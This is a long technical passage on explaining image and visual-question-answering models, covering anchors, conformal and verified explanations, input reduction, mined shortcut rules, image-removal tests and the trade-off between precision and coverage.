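Sets were slightly larger for wrong predictions, by 2.6 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models. Kelly and colleagues propose set size as an extra check on a prediction, but a difference this small would be little help in judging the prediction for any single photograph.

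### What each method promises

All these methods identify part of an image that preserves the label, but they make different claims about the rest of the image.

| Method | Outside the region | Promise | Time per image | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | random copies from D | the label stays the same in at least a share τ of copies, with confidence 1 − δ | about a minute for YOLOv8 in one test | any model that accepts queries |
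| Minimal pixel sets | one fixed fill | the label stays the same in one particular picture | 6 to 16 seconds in one test | tested up to EVA Giant, with about a billion parameters |
| Conformal explainers | one fixed fill | the label stays the same for a chosen share of new images | little, after calibration on many images | tested on ResNet50 |
| Verified explanations | every change within a small bound | the label never changes | seconds to hours | tested up to 230,000 activations |

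Conformal explainers are named after conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set error rates for new ones. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) start with an existing explainer that scores the importance of each pixel. For each image in a calibration set, they find the highest cut-off that preserves the label when they keep only the pixels scoring above it and set the rest to a fixed baseline. They then choose a cut-off low enough to preserve the label for, say, 95 per cent of those images and apply it to new ones. Another version keeps whole superpixels that contain enough high-scoring pixels.

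The guaranteed 95 per cent is a rate over images, so the region for any particular image may fail completely. Anyone who can query the model can check a region with a single masked copy of the image. The proof assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

Alkhatib and Lowry tested six datasets. FastSHAP was the explainer that generally gave the smallest regions. With FastSHAP, whole superpixels and rescaled scores, the regions covered from 27 per cent of the picture for ten kinds of animal to 90 per cent for flowers. The label stayed the same in 91 to 97 per cent of test images, and four of the datasets fell short of the 95 per cent target. These ranges exclude the sixth dataset, playing cards, because its published figures contradict each other.

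A gap in the proof may explain some of the shortfall. A lower cut-off keeps more pixels, and the proof assumes that any region containing a sufficient region is also sufficient. But extra pixels can change the label, as they did when the ladybug was labelled a newt.

Verified explanations use proof instead of sampling. They include VERIX, whose developers ran the overlay test on anchors, and its successor VeriX+. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the basic procedure. It starts with every pixel fixed and considers them in turn. A verifier, a program that analyzes the network's weights, checks whether the label could change if this pixel and all those already released each varied by up to ε. The procedure releases the pixel if the verifier proves that the label could not change. If the verifier finds a variation that alters the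 label, the pixel stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation.

The proof covers every combination of changes within the bound, but the bound is small. For handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 lets a black background pixel become dark grey but not white. The proof therefore does not cover overlays on other photographs.

The proofs are slow because verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. VERIX checks pixels one at a time, and VeriX+ checks them in batches. FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, switches between the two and reuses work from earlier checks. On a network with 100 activations (units that respond non-linearly to their input) and small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, FaVeX took 14 seconds per image, compared with 198 for the VeriX+ strategy and 468 for the VERIX strategy, all with the same verifier.

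The largest network in these tests had 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters, and its developers had trained it specifically for verified robustness. A standard explanation took about four hours for a handwritten digit and seven for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. Each of these pixels was included because the verifier timed out, not because it found a change that altered the label.

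De Palma and colleagues therefore put unresolved pixels in a separate category and let them vary in later checks. This cut the time to 74 minutes for a digit and 109 for a photograph. The digit explanations were still large, at 457 pixels, but the verifier now found label-changing examples for 207 of them and left 249 unresolved. These are averages over only three images per dataset.

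## Question words that fix an answer

Ribeiro and colleagues built their anchors for visual question answering (VQA) from the words of the question. They could instead have used regions of the picture, as anchors for image classifiers do.

### From a question to a rule

One of their examples from 2018 starts with a photograph of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" The construction has four steps:

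1. Send the photograph and the question to the model and record the answer, here "dog".
2. Treat each word of the question as a predicate, such as "the word 'What' is present".
3. Choose a candidate rule, such as {"What"}, and generate many other questions that contain its words.
4. Send each new question to the model with the same photograph, and count how often the answer is "dog" again.

The rule's estimated precision is the share of answers that stay the same, and the search works as it does for superpixels. The photograph never changes, so the method needs no segmentation or fill.

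A seven-word question has only 128 possible rules, far fewer than an image with 15 superpixels. But a word can have dozens of possible replacements, while a superpixel hidden with its mean colour has only one. Each rule therefore covers many questions, and the software still has to estimate its precision from a sample. If the model's answer changes from "dog" to "puppy", that counts as a failure, as it does with "tabby" and "tiger cat".

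Alibi has separate explainers for text, images and tables, but none for VQA. Its text explainer needs only a function that turns a text into a label, according to Seldon's documentation. To search for question anchors, a user can write a function that passes each text to the model with the same photograph.

### Questions built from word pairs

The choice of question generator matters as much here as the choice of fill does for images. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a bigram language model that they had trained on questions. A bigram model chooses each word by looking only at the word before it, so the probability of a whole question is

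$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})$$

where w<sub>i</sub> is the i-th word and w<sub>0</sub> marks the start of the question. Every pair of neighbouring words is likely to sound natural, but nothing keeps the question coherent as a whole. One of the generated questions was "How many are in the picture?" Both "many are" and "are in" are ordinary pairs, and the model has no way to register that the noun is missing. The questions can also be shorter or longer than the original.

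The VQA model in these examples combined a convolutional network for the picture with an LSTM, a network that processes the words in order. For the question "What is the mustache made of?", it output "banana", and the anchor was the word "What". When that word was kept, the answer stayed "banana" about 95 per cent of the time. The generated questions shown include "What is the ground made of?", "What is the bed made of?" and "What is the picture of?" For "How many bananas are in the picture?", the model output "2", and the anchor was "many". It also output "2" when the question asked about people, zebras or planes.

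Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both anchors clearly indicate undesirable behaviour. This is fair, since one picture is unlikely to contain exactly two of each of those things. But the displayed questions are a narrow sample. All the "What" questions begin with "What is", so readers cannot tell from them what the model would output for "What color is the ground?"

The second anchor also depends on the generator. It contains "many" but not "How", although every displayed question begins "How many". In ordinary questions, "How" nearly always comes before "many", so a bigram model will usually supply it. Adding "How" to the anchor would then hardly raise its precision, so the search can leave it out. As a result, the anchor cannot show whether the model responds to "many" alone or to "How many". An inpainting network causes the same problem when it redraws a dog's muzzle next to its ears.

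### Questions built by replacing words

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues reused the generator they had applied to film reviews. It swaps words for similar ones of the same part of speech, which preserves the question's length and most of its grammar, but the new words may not fit together or suit the picture. The resulting questions are therefore odd in a different way from the bigram questions.

This example used an open-ended VQA system from Visual7W, a project that collected questions about pictures. The system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was again "What". It also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The generator made both questions by replacing words in the original. A third generated question, "What animal is shown on this depiction?", is close to a paraphrase of the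 original.

The same photograph provides an exception to the rule. The system answered "white" to "What color is the wall?", but a reader who applied the anchor "What" literally would have predicted "dog". This does not contradict the measured precision, because the generator keeps the number of words fixed and so cannot turn the seven-word question about the animal into the five-word question about the wall. The anchor therefore covers questions built like "What animal is featured in this picture?" and may fail for other questions that start with "What".

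Alibi offers two further generators. One replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. The other hides words and uses a masked language model, a neural network trained to fill gaps in text, to replace them with words that suit the rest of the sentence. The faster mode fills all the gaps in one pass and selects each word independently, so two new words can still clash. The slower mode fills one gap at a time and bases each new word on those already filled in as well as the rest of the sentence.

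The faster mode can also save time by reusing gaps. If the search needs 100 questions, Alibi can make ten versions with gaps and fill each several times, although this reduces the variety. A language model of this kind should produce fewer nonsensical questions, such as ones about toenails in flowcharts. But it processes only the text, so it can still propose questions about objects not in the photograph. Like the bigram model, it will also tend to put "How" back in front of "many".

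### When a repeated answer is a fault

Nonsense questions count towards precision in the same way as sensible ones. Let s be the share of generated questions that a person could answer from the photograph, and let p<sub>s</sub> and p<sub>n</sub> be the precision among the sensible questions and among the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=s\,p_s+(1-s)\,p_n$$

Suppose only one generated question in five is sensible and the model answers "dog" to all the nonsensical ones. The rule then reaches a precision of 0.95 even if the model answers "dog" to only 75 per cent of the sensible questions. Nonsensical questions can also make a good rule fail. If four questions in five are sensible and the answer stays the same for all of them, but for only 70 per cent of the nonsensical ones, the precision falls just short at 0.94. Neither paper reports how many of the generated questions made sense.

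A repeated answer is also sometimes the right one. The three generated questions about the dog photograph illustrate the possibilities.

| Generated question | Model's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What animal is shown on this depiction? | dog | right |
| What floor is featured in this picture? | dog | wrong, because the question is about the floor |
| What toenail is paired in this flowchart? | dog | no right answer exists |

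Only the second row is clear evidence of a fault. The third row shows that the model gives an answer even when the question has none, which is a different kind of weakness.

A reader can judge an anchor by sorting a larger sample in the same way. In a hypothetical sample of 100 generated questions that contain "What", 60 are nonsense, 10 are sensible questions whose right answer is "dog", and 30 are sensible questions with some other right answer. If the model outputs "dog" 96 times, at most four of those 30 questions can have received a different answer, so at least 26 were answered wrongly. Those wrong answers are evidence of a fault, which the precision of 0.96 alone would not be.

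A sensible anchor contains the words that also determine the right answer. For "What color is the wall?", an anchor of "color" and "wall" would be unremarkable, since "white" is correct for almost any reasonable question about that wall's colour. An anchor of "color" alone would be suspicious if the model also answered "white" for a brown dog. Ribeiro and colleagues give anchors for four more questions about the photograph and consider three of them in line with intuition. These are the anchors for the wall question, "Where is the dog?" (answered "on the floor") and "When was this picture taken?" ("during the day"). The exception is the anchor for "Why is he lifting his paw?", which the system answered with "to play".

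Another check compares the model's answers with each other, without needing to know the correct ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro (2018) proposes measuring whether a model's outputs respect simple logical implications. For example, if the model answers "2" to "How many zebras are in the picture?", it should answer "yes" to "Are there any zebras in the picture?" If it answers "no", at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Ribeiro also looks for paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but change the model's answer. An anchor search would not reveal this weakness directly, because it looks for words that keep the answer the same.

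### Deleting words instead of replacing them

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, took a more drastic approach and deleted words without replacing them. They call the procedure input reduction. It measures the importance of a word x<sub>i</sub> by how much the model's confidence in its original answer y falls when that word is missing:

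$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here f(y | x) is the confidence for the full question and f(y | x<sub>−i</sub>) is the confidence without the word. The procedure removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others and repeats as long as the answer stays the same. Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the model's gradients to save time, so their version does not work on a black box. To find the shortest possible question, they also used a beam search that considered up to five of the least important words at each step.

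The VQA model kept its answers when questions were cut to an average of 2.30 words, and its confidence tended to rise slightly. "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", and the answer was still "yellow". For a question about the colour of a skier's backpack, the word "color" was enough to keep the answer "black". "Are the giants playing" was cut to "are", and the answer was still "yes".

People, unlike the model, were much less accurate on the shortened questions. Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and showed the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. Human accuracy was 76.11 per cent with the full questions and 40.60 per cent with the shortened ones. The model's accuracy was 100 per cent on both, but only because the researchers had chosen questions it answered correctly and shortened them in ways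 that kept its answers the same. The comparison therefore shows that the model's answers persisted after the questions had lost much of the information a person would need, not that the model is better at VQA than people.

A shortened question that keeps the model's answer may not contain an anchor. "Flower?" passed because the model still answered "yellow" to that one text. The word "flower" would be an anchor only if the model answered "yellow" to at least 95 per cent of the questions containing it, possibly including "Where is the flower?" Conversely, a model might answer "dog" to nearly every full-length question containing "What" but give a different answer to "What" alone. In the terms used for image regions, input reduction tests only baseline sufficiency, with deletion as the fill.

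Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for being confident about the right answer to a proper question, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about a fragment. They therefore trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading their confidence across many answers when given a shortened question. The VQA model's accuracy on normal questions hardly changed (61.61 per cent before and 61.54 after), while the average shortened question grew from 2.30 to 2.87 words. People answered 51.85 per cent of the new shortened questions correctly. The flower question now shrank only to "What color is flower?"

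The same overconfidence could explain why a model answers "dog" to a question about a toenail, but the extra training might not change the anchor. Anchors depend only on the top answer, so the model could still output "dog" with very low confidence, and this would count as a success. A user who can see the model's confidence could record it for each generated question and check whether most successes are low-confidence answers.

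### Answers after half a question

Two years earlier, in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) gave three models the first part of each question, lengthened it step by step, and recorded how often the answer already matched the one for the full question. Two of the models used attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others.

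| Model | Accuracy with the full question | Same answer after half the question | Share of full accuracy reached after half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 54% | 40% | 68% |
| With attention to picture and question | 57% | 49% | 74% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60% | 45% | 67% |

Agrawal and colleagues say the models often "jump to conclusions". One of their examples resembles the "many" anchor. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", the model without attention output "yes" after "How" and "2" after "How many", and the remaining words did not change the answer. The reference answer was 3, but the dataset's scoring system allows for disagreement between people and gave "2" an accuracy of 90 per cent.

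The averages are less one-sided than this example. For more than half of the questions, the answer after half the words differed from the final one. The model without attention had an accuracy of 24 per cent with the picture alone, about 37 per cent with half the question, and 54 per cent with all of it. The second half of the question added about 17 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the first. The first half of a question may also include the important noun, as in "What type of surface is the man standing on?" The answer to that question changed from "umbrellas" to "shadow" to "kite", then settled on "grass" at the word "surface", when a person would also have enough information to answer.

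This test cannot identify anchors either, because it keeps only the beginning of the question and doesn't replace the rest. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues removed all words of one type at a time. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed most of the answers, more than removing any other type of word. These words were therefore often necessary, whereas an anchor shows that a word is sufficient. For yes-or-no questions, adjectives mattered most, perhaps because many of those questions are about a property, as in "Is the cup empty?"

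The three studies used different models and changed the question in different ways, but all found answers that depended on only a few words. They date from 2016 to 2018, and none shows how current models behave.

### Anchoring the picture as well

Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2016 that an explanation of a VQA model could use the picture, the question or both. In both papers, they computed anchors only for the question, and no published study appears to have computed anchors for the picture and question together.

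To anchor the picture alone, the user would hold the question fixed and hide superpixels, as for an image classifier. For some models, the result might be the empty rule. If a model outputs "2" for any picture when the question starts with "How many", no superpixel has to stay visible. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) warn in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that models can learn to ignore visual information. When Agrawal and colleagues added the question to the picture, about 40 per cent more answers changed than when they added the picture to the question.

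A joint anchor would contain both superpixels and words, and each altered copy would change the rest of the picture and question at once. Combining two separate anchors would not be enough. For example, a model might output "dog" if the dog's face is visible or if the question contains the word "animal". The question anchor is then empty because the face stays visible when only the question varies, and the picture anchor is empty because "animal" stays in the question when only the picture varies. If both inputs vary, and the face and the word each disappear independently half the time, both are missing in a quarter of the copies. The combined empty rule then has a precision of 0.75 and fails. A valid joint anchor would have to include either the face or the word.

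The search would be larger but still feasible. Fifteen superpixels and seven words make 22 predicates and about 4.2 million possible rules, but a greedy search would compare at most 253 of them. Choosing the altered copies would be harder. A random question about a collage of unrelated photographs is even further from normal use than either alteration alone, so a high precision on such pairs would be difficult to interpret.

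## Answer patterns that hold across many images

An anchor for a question keeps the photograph fixed, so it cannot show whether the answer depends on the photograph. Suppose two models answer "dog" to nearly every question containing "What" about a photograph of a dog. The first names the main object in any photograph, whatever the rest of the question asks, and the second answers "dog" for every photograph. The anchor "What" has the same precision for both. A photograph of a bus would distinguish them, because the first would answer "bus" and the second would still answer "dog".

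The second model has an extreme language prior, a tendency to answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge instead of the picture. A language prior is one kind of shortcut, a statistical pattern in the training data that a model can use to often answer correctly without the skill the task is meant to test. Shortcuts can also involve the picture. If a racket nearly always appears with the answer "tennis", a model can learn to check only for a racket and the word "sport".

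### Mining rules from questions and objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for shortcuts in VQA v2, a widely used dataset with about 413,000 training examples. Their method does not query a VQA model. It has four steps:

1. Run an object detector on each photograph and list the objects it finds.
2. Turn each example into a binary vector, a row of 0s and 1s with one position for each of about 13,000 question words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers.
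3. Find the combinations of words, objects and answers that occur together in at least about eight examples.
4. Take each combination that includes an answer and turn it into a rule that predicts this answer from the other items.

For example, the combination of "what", "color", "plant" and "green" becomes the rule that "what", "color" and "plant" lead to the answer "green". The order of the words and the positions of the objects don't affect the rule.

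The support of a rule is the number of examples that meet its conditions, X. Its confidence is the share of those examples in which the rule's answer, a, is correct:

$$\mathrm{conf}(X\rightarrow a)=\frac{n(X,a)}{n(X)}$$

Here n(X) is the support and n(X, a) is the number of examples that meet the conditions and have the answer a. Dancette and colleagues dropped rules with confidence below 30 per cent. Where several rules had the same conditions but different answers, they kept the one with the highest confidence. They also dropped a longer rule if a shorter version with the same answer had higher confidence.

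About 1.12 million rules remained, and roughly 90 per cent of them combined words in the question with objects in the photograph. One such rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98 per cent. It fails on the question "What sport field is in the background?" for a photograph that contains a racket, because the field is for soccer.

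Support divided by the number of examples corresponds to coverage, so the tennis rule covers 0.16 per cent of the training set. Confidence corresponds to precision, except that confidence measures how often a mined rule predicts the dataset's answer, while precision measures how often an anchor predicts the model's answer. The plant rule can therefore have high confidence even if no model uses it, and a model can have an anchor that no pattern in the dataset would suggest. Mined rules also apply to real examples across many photographs, whereas an anchor applies to altered copies of one input.

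### Testing models where the rules fail

To find out whether models rely on such rules, Dancette and colleagues collected the validation examples for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. They found 63,298 of these counterexamples among the 214,354 validation examples. At least one matching rule gives the right answer for another 147,681.

| Model | All examples | Counterexamples | At least one rule is right |
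|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules combined | 42.3% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Question only | 44.1% | 11.6% | 58.6% |
| SAN | 55.6% | 26.6% | 68.5% |
| UpDown | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
| BLOCK | 63.9% | 32.9% | 77.7% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

The four models that used both the question and the picture scored 29 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than on the whole validation set. Models that rely on shortcuts would show such a drop, but other models might too, because removing every question that a common pattern answers leaves more unusual questions, which may be harder for any model.

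Comparing the rules directly with the models' outputs gives better evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the photograph contains a skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT both answered "skateboarding" for all 31 validation examples that matched this rule, including the four where this was wrong. A model that received only the question did not answer "skateboarding" for any of them.

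This agreement rate is in effect a precision, measured on real photographs and against the model's own answers. But the samples are small. Among the rules that Dancette and colleagues list as matching both models perfectly, none has more than 55 validation examples, and the simple test requires 59 for a precision of 0.95. They also picked these rules from a very large set for their high agreement, so some of the perfect scores may be luck.

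Of seven training methods designed to reduce shortcuts, the best raised UpDown's accuracy on the counterexamples by only 0.5 points. The same methods had gained 5 to 20 points on an earlier benchmark that changed how often each answer occurred for a given type of question.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a separate test set for each of nine types of shortcut. Four types use only the question, two use only the objects in the picture, and three use both. For the keyword type, they label each example with the question word most strongly associated with its answer and group the examples that share a keyword. Where a few answers dominate a group, they put the examples with rare answers into the test set. LMH, one of the seven training methods they tested, improved the UpDown model on only a few of the nine test sets, so a model that does well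 on a test for one shortcut may still depend on another.

### Taking the picture away

The models in these studies chose from a list of answers, while current vision-language models write their answers as free text and have learned from far more material than one dataset. Asking the same questions without the pictures is a simple way to look for a language prior in these newer models.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since succeeded by newer models, on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. They were not told that anything was missing, and they often described details of pictures they had never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to guess, its accuracy fell.

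Chance, which these percentages do not subtract, explains only part of the remaining accuracy. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with random choice on three video benchmarks, two of which Asadi and colleagues also used. On VideoMME, random choice scores 25 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 48 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58 per cent without the video. On VideoMMMU, the same three scores were 10, 41 and 61 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that many questions could be answered from general knowledge, or by ruling out absurd options such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor.

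The wording of a benchmark can also contain less obvious clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it outperformed all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the questions contain clues to the answers. But it does not show that a model given the X-ray would ignore it, since a model that can guess an answer from the question may still use the image.

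Removing the pictures had very uneven effects on accuracy in puzzles about objects built from coloured blocks. The table gives the accuracy of three open-weight models in per cent, first with the pictures and then without.

| Task | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the colours | 45 → 0 | 53 → 0 | 38 → 22 |
| Is any column taller than a given height? | 90 → 77 | 83 → 23 | 78 → 23 |
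| Judge the symmetry of the silhouette | 57 → 57 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 58 |
| Count the blocks, no options given | 40 → 0 | 35 → 0 | 22 → 34 |
| Count the blocks, five options | 92 → 56 | 78 → 100 | 80 → 87 |

Gemma's accuracy on the column task fell from 83 per cent with the pictures to 23 per cent without them, but this 60-point drop exaggerates how much the pictures had helped. Without them, Gemma gave the same answer for every object, and that answer was the less common one. Always giving the more common answer, as Qwen did, scored 77 per cent, only six points below Gemma's score with the pictures.

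Gemma's score of 100 per cent without pictures is just as misleading. The five options were in order of size, the correct one was always third, and Gemma chose the third option every time. When it was given the pictures, it sometimes chose another option and scored lower.

Removing only part of the picture is a weaker test. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deletes random image tokens, the units into which a model divides a picture, and then asks the model whether a certain object is present. It reports that the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3 per cent at a "drop ratio" of 0.75, but doesn't make clear whether this means deleting 75 or 25 per cent of the tokens. Either way, the remaining tokens may still show enough of the object for the model to recognise it.

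### Changing the question or the scene

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept 540 images fixed and varied the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It based three on the original question or simpler questions about the image, and the fourth on the image alone to avoid clues from existing text.

All eleven models did worst on the fourth question. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3 per cent on the original questions to 35.9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6 to 31.6, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8 to 10.0. Singla and colleagues put the open models' scores on this question at 10 to 16 per cent, but that range leaves out Qwen3.5-9B, an open model whose 42.0 was the highest score of all.

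The researchers also tested six of the open models without the images, and their accuracy dropped to between 1 and 9 per cent. On the original questions, these models scored 5 to 9 per cent without the images, compared with 40 to 69 per cent with them. Since the models could rarely answer the original questions from the wording alone, their much lower scores on the new questions are probably due more to harder questions than to missing clues in the wording. The new questions were also difficult to write correctly. Human reviewers changed 42.8 per cent of the reference answers for the fourth type.

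Another approach is to use pictures that contradict what a model would expect. For *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated scenes such as a black banana and a burning ice cube, and wrote 4,698 questions about them with five options each. The best model answered about 60 per cent correctly, compared with 96 per cent for people. A model that relied on typical colours would fail on the banana, but so would one that had trouble with unusual generated images. A wrong answer of "yellow", unlike "blue", suggests that the model relied on the typical colour.

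### Cutting off the picture during an answer

A model may need the picture at one stage of its answer and not at another. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* by blocking attention between the answer and the picture, while leaving intact what the model had already computed from the picture. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Blocking it requires access to the model's internals, so the test does not work on a black box.

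In the main task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count the objects of one colour in one quarter of a simple generated scene, reasoning step by step. Blocking the picture before the model had written down the colours it needed reduced accuracy by 16.7 points. Blocking it afterwards made no difference. When the model also couldn't attend to the picture while processing the question, accuracy fell by 29.0 points with the earlier block and 1.4 points with the later one.

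Osaka and colleagues also replaced the stored picture information with that of a recoloured scene that had a different correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count when done before the model had written down the colours, but not afterwards. The picture therefore affected the answer mainly until the relevant details were available as text. When the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, blocking the picture during the answer had no observed effect, as long as the model had access to the picture while processing the question. A test that blocked the picture only during the answer would wrongly suggest that the model had not used it.

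### What an anchor would add

Image-removal tests give an accuracy for a whole benchmark, but they do not identify the words behind a particular answer. An anchor search can find those words for one photograph. The user can then keep the rule and the answer fixed and test them on other photographs:

$$\mathrm{prec}_y(A)=\mathbb{E}_{(v,q)\sim D(\cdot|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(v,q)=y}\right]$$

Here v is a photograph, q is a question containing the words in A, and y is the answer from the original photograph. Both v and q now vary. For the rule "What" and the answer "dog", the second hypothetical model from the start of this section would score 1. The first model's score would be only the share of photographs whose main object is a dog.

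The result depends on which photographs the user chooses. If "color" and "banana" give "yellow" for 95 per cent of ordinary photographs, the model may be right. Photographs of green bananas would be a better test, and mined rules can help find them. A user could collect counterexamples to a rule, such as the one for tennis, and measure how often the model still gives the rule's answer.

### When two answers count as the same

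Measuring precision requires deciding whether two answers are the same. This is easy when a model chooses from a list of 3,000 answers, but a current model might answer "dog", "a golden retriever" or "The animal is a dog lying on the floor". This problem also affects *Mirage Probes* (2026), which identifies answers that may not depend on the image by comparing a model's responses with and without it.

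Requiring identical text is too strict a test of whether two answers match. Osaka and colleagues compared two ways of running the same model on the same 96 inputs, neither of which changed the picture information. The full text was identical in 68 cases (71 per cent), but the final answer was identical in 93 (97 per cent). Whether a rule meets a precision threshold of 0.95 could therefore depend on whether the full text or only the final answer has to match.

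One solution is to require a fixed format. Osaka and colleagues had the model put only its answer on the last line, and counted any response that broke the format as wrong. This works well for numbers and lettered options, but lettered options can introduce a new shortcut, as they did in the block-counting task.

Singla and colleagues instead used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whether answers matched the reference. A judge can accept different wordings, but its mistakes affect the measured precision. If it recognises a share r of the matching answers and wrongly accepts a share w of the others, a rule with true precision p has a measured precision of

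$$\hat p = r\,p + w\,(1-p)$$

With r = 0.96 and w = 0.10, a rule with a true precision of 0.98 scores 0.943 and fails. With a lenient judge that has r = 1 and w = 0.60, a rule with a true precision of 0.90 scores 0.96 and passes. Drawing more copies does not correct either error. The user needs to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand and decide in advance whether "golden retriever" counts as "dog".

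Models that choose their words partly at random may also give different answers to the same question. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, repeating each request with 200 random seeds, and got a range of diagnoses. If a model repeats its original answer only 90 per cent of the time when nothing changes, even a rule that fixes the entire input has a precision of 0.90. It therefore helps to ask the unaltered question several times before searching for an anchor, or to turn off the random choice of words.

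## The trade-off between precision and coverage

Adding a condition to a rule usually makes it more precise, but the rule then applies to fewer inputs. In an invented example, a model answers "dog" to the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the question generator can produce 1,000 equally likely questions.

| Words that must stay | Questions covered | Answered "dog" | Precision | Coverage |
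|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 430 | 0.43 | 1 |
| What | 400 | 388 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| What, picture | 100 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| What, animal | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| all seven words | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With the precision threshold τ at 0.95, three of these rules qualify, and the method chooses "What" because it covers the most questions. With τ at 0.98, "What" no longer qualifies, and the method chooses "What, animal", which covers 340 fewer questions. The model answers "dog" to 328 of those questions and something else to the other 12, so the user gives up 328 correct predictions to avoid 12 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong prediction is.

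The table counts every question the generator can produce, so its precisions are exact. If a search had drawn these questions as a sample, neither winner would have passed the simple test with δ = 0.05. Establishing a true precision of 0.95 takes 614 questions when the observed precision is 0.97, and establishing 0.98 takes 149 questions when the rule has no failures. A higher threshold therefore requires more queries and reduces coverage.

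The example also shows why the method sets a precision threshold instead of looking for the most precise rule. Wang and colleagues warn that maximising this kind of measure makes explanations more complex for tiny improvements. Here, maximising precision would favour "What, animal" or the full question over "What" for a gain of three percentage points.

### Why a longer rule can be less precise

Coverage can never rise when a rule gets longer, because every question that contains "What" and "animal" also contains "What". Precision has no such regularity. Let A be a rule, a the new condition, and q the share of the copies covered by A in which a also holds. Then

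$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=q\,\mathrm{prec}(A\wedge a)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{prec}(A\wedge\neg a)$$

The old rule's precision is an average over the copies that the new rule still covers and the copies that it drops. Adding a condition therefore raises precision only if the model keeps its label more often on the copies still covered than on those dropped. In the table, 100 of the 400 "What" questions also contain "picture", and the model answers "dog" to 94 per cent of those and 98 per cent of the other 300. The longer rule drops the more consistent group, so its precision falls below a threshold of 0.95 that the shorter rule meets.

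The same can happen in a photograph when an extra region contains evidence for a different label. In the ladybug example, the predicted label changed from ladybug to newt when a few more pixels were visible.

Adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision, which makes it harder to check whether an anchor is as short as possible. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) points out that a rule can fall below the precision threshold τ whenever any single condition is removed and still contain a smaller rule that meets it. Suppose τ is 0.95, and the muzzle, a leash and a ball together have a precision of 0.96, the muzzle with either of the others has 0.945, and the muzzle alone has 0.955. A user who tried removing one superpixel at a time would conclude that the leash and the ball were both needed. The usual search starts with single superpixels, so it would test the muzzle alone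 before any longer rule.

One extreme is the empty rule, which has a coverage of 1 and a precision here of 0.43. The other is the rule that fixes the whole input, which Ribeiro and colleagues called "perfectly precise (yet useless)" in 2016.

For tables, even a rule with a condition on every feature may not reach the precision threshold, because the software divides numbers into ranges. A condition might only specify that a person's age is between 28 and 37. If the model's prediction changes at 33, the rule still covers people on both sides of the change. According to Seldon's documentation, this means that in some cases no rule can meet the threshold.

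### What coverage counts in an image

An image anchor of k superpixels has a coverage of (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is the probability that the software hides each superpixel. Alibi sets p to 0.5 by default, but its *anchor image fashion mnist* example uses 0.8 when explaining why a small network recognises a pullover.

| Superpixels in the anchor | Coverage at p = 0.5 | Coverage at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
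| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |

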